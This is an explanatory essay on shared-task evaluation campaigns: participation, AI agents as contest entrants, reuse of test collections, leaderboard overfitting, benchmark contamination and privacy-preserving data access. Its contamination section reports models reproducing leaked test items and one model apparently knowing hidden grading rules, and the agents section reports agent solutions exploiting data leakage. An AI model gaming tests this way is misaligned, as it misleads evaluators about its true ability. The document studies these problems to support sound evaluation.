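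Teams also get an outside measurement of their method. They can't tune a system to answers they haven't seen, so other researchers have more reason to trust this score than one from the team's own test.

Participants are very likely to get a publication, and reviewers do not particularly favour positive results. About 91% of the teams that Nissim and colleagues counted published a description of their system. The share was slightly higher for company-only teams (97%) than for teams without a company (90%), which is surprising because some respondents to the 2017 survey found industry reports vague. A paper that nearly every team gets probably does little for an established researcher, but it can be a useful first publication for a student.

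Participants also meet people who work on the same problem, and 31% of the imaging teams gave networking as a reason for entering. Some participants find jobs through contests. Richard and colleagues mention a company that sells the expertise of Kaggle's top-ranked competitors, but they don't say how many participants are hired this way.

### Shared tasks in teaching

A university course can enter a shared task with little extra work, because students have to do coursework anyway. In *Shared Tasks as Tutorials*, Elstner, Loebe and colleagues describe ten information retrieval courses at the German universities of Leipzig and Halle-Wittenberg. Groups of two to four students built a simple search system for a current CLEF task, improved it, and wrote a report in the form of a scientific paper. The report counted for 75% of the grade and a talk for the rest. A system's score did not affect the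 grade, and each group decided after its talk whether to enter officially. In the courses whose schedule fitted the campaign's, 26 of 42 groups entered.

At Leipzig, students rated their overall satisfaction at 4.33 out of 5 in courses with shared tasks and 4.27 in earlier courses without them. They rated the workload the same. Courses without shared tasks scored slightly better on how clear the goals were and how well the parts fitted together, apparently because the campaign's dates did not match the term. With only 59 and 70 questionnaires, these differences are too small to mean much. The ratings also measure how much students liked the course, which can differ from how much they learned.

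Teachers reported different effects on their workload. A lecturer at Padua found a shared-task course more time-consuming than lectures with a final exam, because the students needed constant contact. One at Bochum, who set a similar exercise in robotics, noticed little difference. At Weimar, software scored the students' systems, which saved time compared with marking an assignment every two weeks. But the scores only showed who had passed, so the teachers needed another way to assign grades.

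### AI agents as entrants

The figures above come from a time when people wrote most of the code themselves. AI agents can now write it, run the experiments and prepare a submission, so a basic entry takes people much less work.

Clark, in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, tested how far they could get without expert help. Clark works for DrivenData, a company that runs data science contests, and gave two agents the materials from three of its contests. One was Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 4.5 model, and the other was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 Codex. Each had 24 hours and one mid-range GPU. Clark prompted them to continue when they stopped but gave no technical advice. Their final submissions would have ranked as follows:

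| Contest | Entrants on the leaderboard | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying animals in photographs (practice) | 573 | 51st | 20th |
| Predicting who gets vaccinated (practice) | 2,277 | 251st | 297th |
| Scoring recordings of children's reading exercises (prize) | 37 | 33rd | 19th |

In the practice contests, someone with no knowledge of data science could have beaten nearly 90% of the field or more. The agents did worse in the prize contest, where Claude Code's final submission scored below the sample solution that every entrant receives. Both agents avoided long training runs and often chose a final version that did worse on the test data than an earlier one. When Clark let Codex run for nine days on the prize contest, its best version would have come seventh. These models are now about a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

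Skilled participants get more out of AI agents. In March 2026, an entrant from the chip company NVIDIA used three language models to win one of Kaggle's Playground contests. *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* reports that the language models wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, and that the winning entry combined 150 of the resulting models. NVIDIA sells the hardware for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the story. But Lukyanenko, in *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, gives a similar account of a three-month contest on the geology of oil and gas wells. Lukyanenko decided what to try, agents wrote almost all of Lukyanenko's code, and the team came 93rd out of more than 6,000.

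A campaign may take more work in total even if each entry takes less. In the twelve-team example, suppose that agents reduce development from 80 hours to 20. Each entry then takes 100 hours, and the total falls from twelve person-months to 7.5. But if the lighter workload attracts twice as many teams, the total rises to fifteen, and the organisers have twice as many runs to score and papers to review. Teams that want to win may also use the time they save to run more experiments, as the NVIDIA entrant did. If all of them do this, they all spend more on computing without improving their rank.

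Contest rules can limit this spending. Kaggle entries to the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, have to run on fixed hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry made of agents that write and test small programs for each puzzle. It scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, one of the puzzle sets, with four GPUs and twelve hours. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private test rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. However, the hardware limit applies only to the final run, and a high rank still took a great deal of expert work. The developers had to heavily compress and retrain a model with 176 billion parameters to fit it onto the four GPUs, and they trained a second model to speed it up.

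Clark notes that contests with sensitive data often forbid entrants to send it to outside companies, which rules out agents that run on those companies' servers. Entrants can instead run open models on their own machines, and the ARC Prize results suggest that such models can now be very good.

Other organisers have accepted agents. ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules*, for a contest at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes coding agents as "allowed and expected", subject to conditions. Individual challenges can restrict entrants to open models or limit their hardware. Every team must also submit a written report and comment on other teams' drafts.

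In contests like these, a good rank is weaker evidence of a person's programming ability than it used to be. A silver medal like Lukyanenko's shows an employer that the holder can direct agents well, which is a different skill but may be just as useful. Banning agents would keep ranks meaningful as evidence of programming ability only if organisers could enforce the ban. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, the best human scored 498.27 out of 600. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 on the same problems, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions. Supervisors in an exam hall can stop contestants from using such a system, but organisers who receive runs over the internet can't.

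A rank can still be good evidence about a system if the test is sound. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-written digest of a research paper, reports that most agent-made solutions to 220 data science tasks contained at least one error of method. One of these errors was leakage, in which a model learns from information it would not have in real use. Solutions with leakage tended to score higher. A held-out test set exposes some of these mistakes, such as the overfitting that Clark saw, but it can't expose a leak in the data that the organisers hand out, because the test data will usually contain the same leak. Agents can try hundreds of approaches in a day, so they are more likely than a human team to find and exploit such a leak without anyone noticing.

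## Reusing a costly dataset after the campaign

A campaign pays for its dataset once, and other researchers can go on using it for decades. If the dataset costs F to build and each user spends a further c on getting it to work, then with n users

average cost per use = F/n + c.

For the main collection of the eighth TREC, in 1999, NIST's assessors made 86,830 relevance judgments on 50 topics. If a judgment takes one minute and an hour of work costs 50 euros, the judging costs about 72,000 euros. Richard and colleagues allow 960 hours for organising a contest, which adds 48,000 euros and brings F to about 120,000 euros, or 2,900 for each of the 41 groups that took part. If another 200 groups use the collection later, each group's share of F falls to about 500 euros. If c is a day's work (400 euros), each use costs about 900 euros in total, while a group that built its own collection would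 pay the full 120,000.

The true F could be much higher. The RTI study, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), puts TREC's 1999 spending across all tracks at 1.85 million dollars in 2009 prices. Even if this one collection had used the whole sum, the cost spread over 241 users would be about 7,700 dollars each.

The figure of 200 later users is a guess, but popular collections probably have more. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 citations of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track at two conferences in 2024. Of the 93 US researchers in the RTI survey, 91 had used a TREC test collection and 44 had used one for a task that TREC never studied. Most respondents had also attended a TREC workshop, so these shares are probably higher than in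 the field as a whole.

Rowe and colleagues argue that private firms invest too little in shared data because most of the benefit goes to others. A company that funded the 1999 collection would have paid the full 120,000 euros but made only one of the 241 uses.

Later users need the documents, the topics, the judgments, and the scoring program with its settings. The judgments must list the documents judged not relevant, so that users can tell them apart from those nobody judged. Users also need a licence. The 1999 collection, for example, includes *Financial Times* and *Los Angeles Times* articles, which NIST does not own. Organisers cannot pass some data on to later users at all.

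### How participants help to make the answer key

Pooling keeps F manageable, but it also limits who can use the collection fairly. At the eighth TREC, the 41 groups submitted 129 runs, each with a ranked list of documents for every topic. The organisers chose 71 runs and took the top 100 documents for each topic from each run. They merged these lists, removed duplicates and gave the remaining documents to an assessor, who did not know which system had found which document. The scoring program treats every document outside this pool as irrelevant.

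The pools averaged 1,737 documents per topic, about 0.3% of the 525,000 in the collection. If the 71 lists had not overlapped, each topic would have had 7,100 documents to judge.

Participants' unpaid searching adds many relevant documents to a collection. Thirteen of the 129 runs were "manual", meaning that a person helped the system, for example by rewording the query or reading some of the results. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, report that 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents in the judgments, almost a quarter, came only from manual runs. The organisers of the first NTCIR workshops ran their own manual searches to improve their pools.

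### A correct answer that counts as wrong

Suppose that somebody builds a new system years later and tests it on the rail strikes topic. The old judgments list twelve relevant documents. (The documents here are again made up.)

| Rank | Document returned by the new system | Old judgment | Actually relevant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Workers at a Chicago commuter railway vote to strike while contract talks go on | relevant | yes |
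| 2 | Philadelphia train drivers to walk out on Monday after wage talks collapse | none | yes |
| 3 | Third day of a walkout on a Canadian freight line; mediators meet both sides | relevant | yes |
| 4 | A history of the American railway strikes of the 1890s | not relevant | no |
| 5 | Strike deadline nears at a New Jersey railway as pay talks stall | relevant | yes |

The Philadelphia article contains neither "rail" nor "strike", so the older systems ranked it too low for the pool. The scoring program therefore counts it as irrelevant and gives the new system a precision of 3/5 = 0.6, the same as the older system in the earlier example. The true figure is 4/5 = 0.8. The program also reports a recall of 3/12 = 0.25 for both systems, but there are thirteen relevant documents, so the true recall is 4/13 = 0.31 for the new system and 3/13 = 0.23 for the older one.

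Missing judgments like this one can only lower the new system's score, so the result stands if the system still beats the pooled ones. If it doesn't, the researcher can't tell whether the method is no better or the judgments are incomplete, and may give up on a good idea.

### Leaving out one team

Organisers can estimate the size of this problem by pretending that one of the teams never took part. Voorhees describes this procedure, called "leave out uniques", in *Building Reusable Test Collections*. The organisers delete from the judgments every relevant document that only this team found. They then score all the runs with both the full and the reduced judgments, and compare the two rankings. They repeat this for every team. If a team's runs drop sharply in the ranking without its own contributions, a future system could be ranked too low for the same reason.

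Zobel (1998) used a version of this test on the early TREC collections and found that comparisons between systems appeared reliable. Leaving out the relevant documents that only one run had found changed that run's score by an average of 0.5% on one collection and 2.2% on another. But measured recall was too high throughout, because many relevant documents had probably never entered a pool. According to TREC's summary of the study, the missing documents were spread roughly evenly over the systems but very unevenly over the topics. Every system therefore lost about the same amount of credit, so the ranking could be sound even though the relevance judgements were incomplete.

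The test can miss gaps in the judgments when all the participating systems work alike. Hardly any document is then unique to one team, so deleting the unique ones changes little and the collection passes, even though a different kind of system could still find many relevant documents that nobody judged. Later researchers have tried to repair such gaps as well as measure them. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) used language models to judge the documents that were missing after one team was left out.

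### Larger collections and the limits of pooling

Zobel's result depended on pools that were deep enough for the collection, and collections soon grew faster than the budgets for judging them. Most search systems rank documents that contain the query words first. In a collection of half a million documents, a pool of the top 100 also includes relevant documents with other wording. In a much larger collection, documents that contain the query words fill the whole pool.

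TREC met this problem in 2005, with a collection of about a million news articles and pools made from each run's top 55 documents per topic. One run used queries built from articles that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection, so it relied much less on the words in the topic titles. It scored only slightly above the median, but the 2,750 documents it added to the pools included about 405 relevant ones that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. Without them, its score would have been 23% lower. For 48 of the 50 topics, relevant documents contained the title words more often in the new collection than in the older one. The judgments therefore favoured systems that match title words, and only one unusual run had revealed this.

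Choosing more carefully which documents to judge is only a partial solution. Some methods update the choice during judging and favour the runs that have produced relevant documents so far. These methods find more relevant documents for the same money, but Voorhees points out that the goal is an unbiased set of them. In one simulation with an average of 300 judgments per topic, a single run supplied a third of the relevant documents for one topic, which gave that run an advantage over the others.

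The 2021 Deep Learning track had an even larger collection, and most of its topics had too many relevant documents. In *Too many Relevants*, Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) report that the judging budget ran out before the assessors had seen an adequate sample, and they conclude that the collection is not reusable. Measures based only on the top few results did not help either, because many systems easily reached the maximum score. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* finds similar weaknesses in the ClueWeb collections, which are large sets of web pages. Their pools "lack resilience" and mainly suit measures that concentrate on the top ranks.

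### Old collections and neural systems

Around 2019, neural search systems began to beat traditional ones when they had enough training data. They can recognise relevant documents that share few words with the query, and older pools might have missed such documents. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) noted that most collections were older than these systems and gave the lack of fair test collections as a possible reason why neural methods had been slow to succeed in search.

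Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin tested this on the 1999 collection. They produced three neural runs and two keyword runs, added 52 old runs that had never been in the pools, and took the top 50 documents from each. NIST's assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant ones (4%), with none for 18 of the 50 topics. Voorhees and colleagues then ranked all 134 runs with the old and the expanded judgments, and the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was above 0.99.

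That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because 129 of the 134 runs were old ones and 71 of those had been in the original pools. The ranks of the five new runs are better evidence. Two didn't change, two changed by one place and one changed by two. Ranks could change more on single topics. On one topic with few known answers, a neural run rose 53 places, although its score only rose from 0.002 to 0.019.

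A more serious limitation is that the neural runs were not very good. Voorhees and colleagues had trained the models on other data and did not tune them, and two of the three did worse than plain keyword search. A stronger system might have found more of the missing documents. They reply that a system would be scored unfairly only if, on many topics, it found many unknown relevant documents and ranked them above most of the known ones, which they consider unlikely. That seems right for this collection, with its deep pools and good manual runs. They do not extend the claim to collections with shallow pools, which were the concern of the 2020 paper, so the two results are compatible.

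A large judging budget paid for a collection that was used for more than twenty years. A smaller budget might have saved money in 1999 but left later researchers with a collection they couldn't trust.

### How repeated testing wears out a test set

Even a complete answer key can become less useful with use. Suppose that a team tries 100 versions of a system that are all equally good and would each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone gives each version's score a standard deviation of

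√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 83%. The extra three points come from a lucky match with these 1,000 questions and would disappear on new ones. This is overfitting to the test set, and it doesn't require anyone to cheat or even to look at the questions. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because versions of the same system tend to make the same mistakes.

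The same thing can happen across a whole field. If hundreds of teams publish only the methods that did well on one test set, later researchers adopt methods that suit that test set partly by chance, even if they run the test only once themselves.

The problem is clearest on contest sites, because entrants see their score after every submission. Kaggle limits the number of submissions and splits the test data in two, using one part for the public leaderboard during the contest and the other for the final ranking. This protects the final result, but the public scores can still be too high.

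Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule for releasing scores that limits how much entrants can learn from them. The organisers choose a step size, η. When a submission comes in, they compute its error rate on the test data and compare it with the entrant's best so far:

- if the new error rate is lower than the best by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η;
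- otherwise, it shows the old best again.

With η = 0.01 and a previous best of 0.20, a submission with an error rate of 0.195 leaves the displayed score at 0.20, while one with 0.183 appears as 0.18. The entrant can't tell whether a failed attempt was slightly better or much worse than the previous best, and so can't build on small accidental gains. Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however often somebody submits.

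Blum and Hardt proved that with k submissions and n test examples, the error of the leaderboard they designed grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √k by ten, but the cube root of log k by only 1.26.

These are worst cases, in which an entrant deliberately attacks the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt also applied a version of the Ladder to the real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Little overfitting had occurred, and the differences between the Ladder's ranking and Kaggle's were not statistically significant. This shows that the rule does little harm when entrants are honest, but not that it was necessary in this contest. The rule also hides real improvements smaller than η, and an entrant can weaken it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding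 of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### What researchers found when they checked

One of the first large checks, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019), compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for the smaller CIFAR-10. They then tested a decade's worth of models on both the old and the new images.

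Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into parts:

drop = effect of fitting to the old test set + difference in difficulty + chance.

Chance could explain only about one point on ImageNet. If fitting to the old test set had caused the rest, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers could build on years of earlier results on the same images. In fact they lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the relation was roughly

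new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point gained on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by selecting only the easiest candidates. A reused test set could therefore still show which model was better, but its absolute scores depended heavily on how people had chosen the images.

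These findings describe image classifiers up to about 2018 and Kaggle contests of the same period. Developers mostly knew what was in their training data, which normally did not include the test answers. Neither condition is safe to assume for language models, which learn from huge amounts of web text.

Search collections also show signs of becoming less reliable with age. Parry and colleagues had eight retrieval researchers re-judge the 43 topics of the 2019 Deep Learning collection, with two new assessors per topic. The new assessors often disagreed with the old judgments. The ranking of systems stayed similar, with a tau of about 0.88 to 0.90, but some systems that use large language models, or learned from them, dropped considerably.

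Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, ranking the documents by the assessors' averaged judgments. On a scale from 0 to 1, these rankings scored 0.81 against the original judgments, and the leading systems have scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would probably be reproducing the original assessors' personal opinions of what is relevant. Parry and colleagues take this as evidence that "test collections can expire".

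The human ceiling is better evidence that systems have been fitted to the old judgments than the drops in rank are. Parry and colleagues suspect that one system dropped because it is sensitive to the order in which it receives the documents, which is unrelated to such fitting. But developers can fit a system to this collection without ever testing on it, because they often train new models to imitate older ones chosen for doing well on it.

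### When the test is in the training data

Contamination is the more direct way for a public test set to lose its value. A language model trained on the questions and answers can repeat them, even if nobody has selected versions of the model by their test scores. This can happen by accident, because developers often can't be sure what their training data contain.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a public test, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the text matched exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing, and did not appear in the input.

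Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions. In one of them it copied the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and 80% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and less than 1% of GSM8K.

Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

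The 68.6 may understate ERNIE's true ability, because the method gives no credit for a leaked question even if the model could have solved it unaided. The published figures allow a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. On HumanEval, it solved all six problems it had not reproduced. It may have seen those problems in training too, so the high scores don't rule out help from leakage. The experiment shows that the model saw the tests, but not how many points it gained from them.

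Changing the questions slightly is another way to check. Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment with MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 known programming tasks. Moonshot's model Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, part of this drop could be because the altered tasks are harder.

The model's reasoning is stronger evidence that it knew hidden grading rules. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. An automatic judge found that the model appeared to know hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous model, Kimi-K3.

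Retrieval collections are also exposed, since their judgments are public. Parry and colleagues had their assessors use a special search engine because ordinary ones might have led them to the old judgments. A company collecting training data can find anything that a search engine can.

### Keeping a test usable

Some precautions take almost no effort. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) mentions adding a unique string of characters to a test, so that developers can filter out web pages that contain it. If a model can later produce the string, it was probably trained on the test. But the filter only works if developers use it and everyone who copies the questions also copies the string.

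Writing fresh questions for each round, as TREC does, is more reliable than reusing old ones, but it is expensive. If only the 41 participants can use the 1999 collection before it becomes unreliable, its fixed cost per use stays at 2,900 euros instead of falling to 500. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because one year's questions may be harder. Organisers can deal with this by running a few older systems on the new questions.

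TREC-COVID, a 2020 campaign on searching the medical literature about the pandemic, used a cheaper compromise. It held five rounds within a few months, and each later round kept the old topics and added five new ones. Before scoring a round, the organisers removed from each topic's results the documents they had already judged for it, so teams gained nothing by returning known answers. The number of judgments grew from about 8,500 after the first round to 69,000 after the last. However, each round's scores used only that round's judgments, so the scores were less stable.

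Organisers can also keep a test set private and run the systems themselves, as the ARC Prize does for its final scores. One test set can then last for several years, although entrants still learn a little from every score they receive, so a rule like the Ladder remains useful. Outsiders can't check a private test for errors, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that keeping test data private makes independent verification harder. It proposes publishing the data in a form that is usable for evaluation but that models can't learn from. A test is also hard to keep private when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the organisers have to send the questions there.

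The strongest protection is to set the test before anyone has the answers, because a model can't have memorised an answer that did not exist when it was trained. CASP comes close by using unpublished protein structures, and a forecasting contest can ask about events that have not yet happened. This method works only for questions that somebody will later answer anyway, and participants have to wait for their results. Each question also works only once, because later models can learn the published answer.

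## Working on sensitive data without releasing it

In the data-to-algorithms arrangement, every team downloads the test data, so organisers can use it only if they are allowed to distribute those data, and often they aren't. Hopfgartner and colleagues point out that the law often allows hospitals to release anonymised patient records. But only software can anonymise a large collection, and the owners of the data usually don't trust it. Companies keep their internal documents secret, so outsiders can't easily test search engines for them. Twitter's terms forbade passing on collections of tweets, and copyright prevents MIREX, a campaign on music analysis, from distributing recordings.

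### Two releases that went wrong

On 4 August 2006, the internet company AOL put a file of its users' web searches on its research website. In a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, the World Privacy Forum (2006) counted 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, covering March to May of that year. A spokesman quoted in eWEEK's *AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill* said that AOL had wanted to give academics new research tools and had not vetted the release properly.

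AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but all the searches from one account had the same number, so anyone could read three months of a person's searches together. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people called Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular housing development. The *New York Times* followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers (quoted in Schneier, 2006, *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*).

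AOL deleted the file within three days, but people had already copied it, and copies are still online. AOL's chief technology officer resigned, and users sued. According to Hopfgartner and colleagues, researchers outside the search companies have not received query logs since.

In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. It released about 100 million dated ratings from 480,000 customers, again with numbers instead of names. Film ratings seem much less revealing than searches, but a combination of them can identify a person. Suppose somebody knows three unusual films that a customer rated, and 1% of all customers rated each of them. If people chose films independently, the number of customers expected to have rated all three would be

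480,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.5.

In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas at Austin published an analysis of the customer ratings released for the Netflix Prize. Eight ratings, of which two could be wrong, were enough to single out 99% of customers if the dates were known to within two weeks. They also compared the ratings with a few dozen public profiles on the Internet Movie Database and found two almost certain matches. Anyone who makes such a match can see the other films that person rated on Netflix, which may hint at their politics or sexuality.

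Netflix paid the prize in 2009 and planned a second contest. Customers then sued, including a mother who feared the data would expose her as a lesbian, and the Federal Trade Commission raised concerns. Netflix settled the case in March 2010 and cancelled the second contest.

### De-identified records under a signed agreement

Participants in the i2b2 campaigns, which a research centre in Boston started in 2006, work with real hospital notes. Harvard Medical School has continued the campaigns under the name n2c2 since 2018. The organisers replace names, dates and other identifying details with invented ones, and each team signs a data use agreement before downloading the notes. The notes remain readable, and teams can use their own computers and tools. ArchEHR-QA, a 2025 task on answering patients' questions from their hospital notes, used a similar arrangement.

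Sharing de-identified records takes few resources from anyone, but it depends on thorough de-identification and on participants keeping their word. In 2014, de-identification was one of the i2b2 tasks, using 1,304 records from 296 patients. Only three of the ten teams scored above 0.9 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Even a system that finds 95% of the names leaves the rest in the text, so people also have to check the records.

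An agreement also can't undo a leak. It lets the hospital hold somebody responsible, which AOL could not do, but it may be difficult to enforce against a team in another country.

### Access through a search interface

For its track on searching Twitter, TREC at first distributed only the identification numbers of the tweets, to try to comply with the company's terms. In 2011 and 2012, each team downloaded the tweets from Twitter with a program supplied by the organisers. Having every team rebuild the whole collection this way would not have worked for a much larger one. Teams that downloaded at different times could also end up with different collections, because users delete tweets.

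From 2013, the organisers kept a single collection and let teams' programs query it through a search interface, so the teams never held the data. The organisers could therefore use a larger collection, and all the teams searched the same one.

However, participants could only work with what the interface returned. A team could reword the queries or reorder the results, but it couldn't test a new way of indexing the tweets. An interface also does little to protect secret data, because anyone who can send enough queries can collect much of it. It suited the tweets because they were already public and the problem was redistributing them.

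### Sending software to the data

In the algorithms-to-data arrangement, participants submit a program, and the organisers run it where the data are. VISCERAL, the campaign on three-dimensional medical scans, worked this way. *Overview of the VISCERAL Challenge at ISBI 2015* (Goksel, Foncubierta-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2015) describes the steps a team went through.

The team first signed a data-use agreement. The organisers then gave it a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Microsoft's cloud, with access to 80 training scans. Radiologists had outlined up to 20 organs and other structures on these scans. The team installed its program, tuned it on the scans and submitted the whole virtual machine.

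At that point the organisers locked the team out. A script checked that the program's output files had the right format and then ran the program on the hidden test scans. It copied the resulting outlines to separate storage, deleted them from the machine and returned the machine to the team. The outlines were scored against the radiologists' own. The team saw its scores on a private page and could choose to publish them. It had to wait at least a week before submitting again, so that it couldn't tune its program to the test scans.

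One of the main scores was the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of the program's outline + size of the radiologist's outline).

Suppose the radiologist marks 1,000 points of a scan as liver, the program marks 900, and 855 points are in both sets. The score is then 2 × 855 / 1,900 = 0.90. In the 2015 round, the best score was 0.933 for the liver but only 0.423 for the pancreas.

The locked machine kept the test fair but did little to protect patients' privacy, because teams could also download the training scans to their own computers. For privacy, the organisers relied on a licence and anonymisation, much as i2b2 did. *Cloud-based Evaluation of Anatomical Structure Segmentation and Landmark Detection Algorithms* (Jiménez-del-Toro, Müller and colleagues, 2016) reports that the organisers removed names, blurred faces and deleted the serial numbers of implants.

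If participants may not see any of the real data, they need other data to train their programs on. In *Evaluation-as-a-Service*, Hanbury, Müller and colleagues (2015) suggest giving them artificial data. But a team may then not find out how well its program works on real records until it receives its scores.

TIRA is a platform that offers the same kind of service to many campaigns. The PAN tasks on plagiarism and authorship have used it since 2012, and the CoNLL language-processing tasks since 2015. TIRA copies each team's virtual machine into a closed environment without internet access, runs the program there, saves the output and deletes the copy, so the program can't send the test data out or keep them on its disk. By 2018, more than 100 teams had submitted software to the CoNLL tasks through TIRA, and Hopfgartner and colleagues report that participation did not fall.

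Government agencies use this arrangement too. NIST, for example, tests face recognition programs on visa photographs and police mugshots, which it couldn't give to the developers.

### Who gains and who pays

Participants gain access to data they could not otherwise use. Their programs also run on the same hardware, so a large laboratory can't win by running its program on a bigger computer, although it can still train it on one.

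Participants have to reinstall all their software on an unfamiliar machine. Some programs need to contact a licence server and fail without an internet connection, and others need graphics processors that the host doesn't offer. VISCERAL participants complained of a loss of control because they were used to looking at the data and checking early results by eye. If a program fails on an unusual scan unlike any in the training data, its developers may learn about it only after the contest, if at all. In a survey of participants in NewsREEL, the news recommendation campaign, respondents called the initial setup a burden, and changes to the interface frustrated some of them. Most still appreciated the arrangement because they had learned new skills.

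Because the organisers keep the submitted programs as well as the output files, they can score all the old programs again when they obtain additional correct answers, without involving the participants. VISCERAL's organisers also ran the programs on scans that no radiologist had outlined and merged the programs' outlines to create a larger training set. The merged outlines were less accurate than the radiologists' but more accurate than those of the best single program.

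However, the organisers take on the computing bill, the support work and the responsibility for security. A typical team in the medical imaging survey used about 530 euros' worth of computing. Providing that much to each team would cost the organisers about 6,400 euros for twelve teams and about 32,000 for sixty. In cloud-based campaigns, the organisers also paid for machines that some participants left running without using them.

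Much of this spending produces no results. In VISCERAL's three anatomy rounds, 164 participants registered and 61 received virtual machines, but only 12 research groups submitted a program. Dropping out is also common in ordinary campaigns, but it costs their organisers almost nothing.

When a campaign runs participants' software on the data owners' servers, the owners can find out which methods work best without releasing the data, but everyone else depends on the host. If the organisers of an ordinary campaign run out of money, participants still have their copies of the data, and another institution can store the originals cheaply. A campaign that runs participants' software needs computers and staff for as long as anyone wants to use it. Hopfgartner and colleagues therefore think project grants are the wrong way to pay for it and suggest partnerships between public bodies and companies.

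### Evaluation spread over many hospitals

VISCERAL's organisers could collect all the scans in one place. When hospitals are not allowed to send their data elsewhere, organisers have to send the programs to each hospital instead. The largest test of this so far seems to be the 2022 round of FeTS, a contest on outlining brain tumours in MR scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32 institutions on six continents tested 41 models. Only five of these models came from the contest's entrants, although 35 teams had registered for its two tasks. The organisers took the other 36 from an earlier contest.

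The test covered more than four times as many cases as the earlier contest, and it revealed problems that a smaller test could have missed. The best model reached a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions, but it did noticeably worse at some, and it failed on individual patients even at hospitals that had contributed training data. A hospital considering such a model therefore can't rely on the model's average score at other institutions.

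Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model and patient. At two euros an hour, that comes to only 172 euros. Most of the effort went into getting the software to work on 32 different computer systems, which took several weeks of emails, video calls and log files. Even so, five institutions could run only some of the models, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking.

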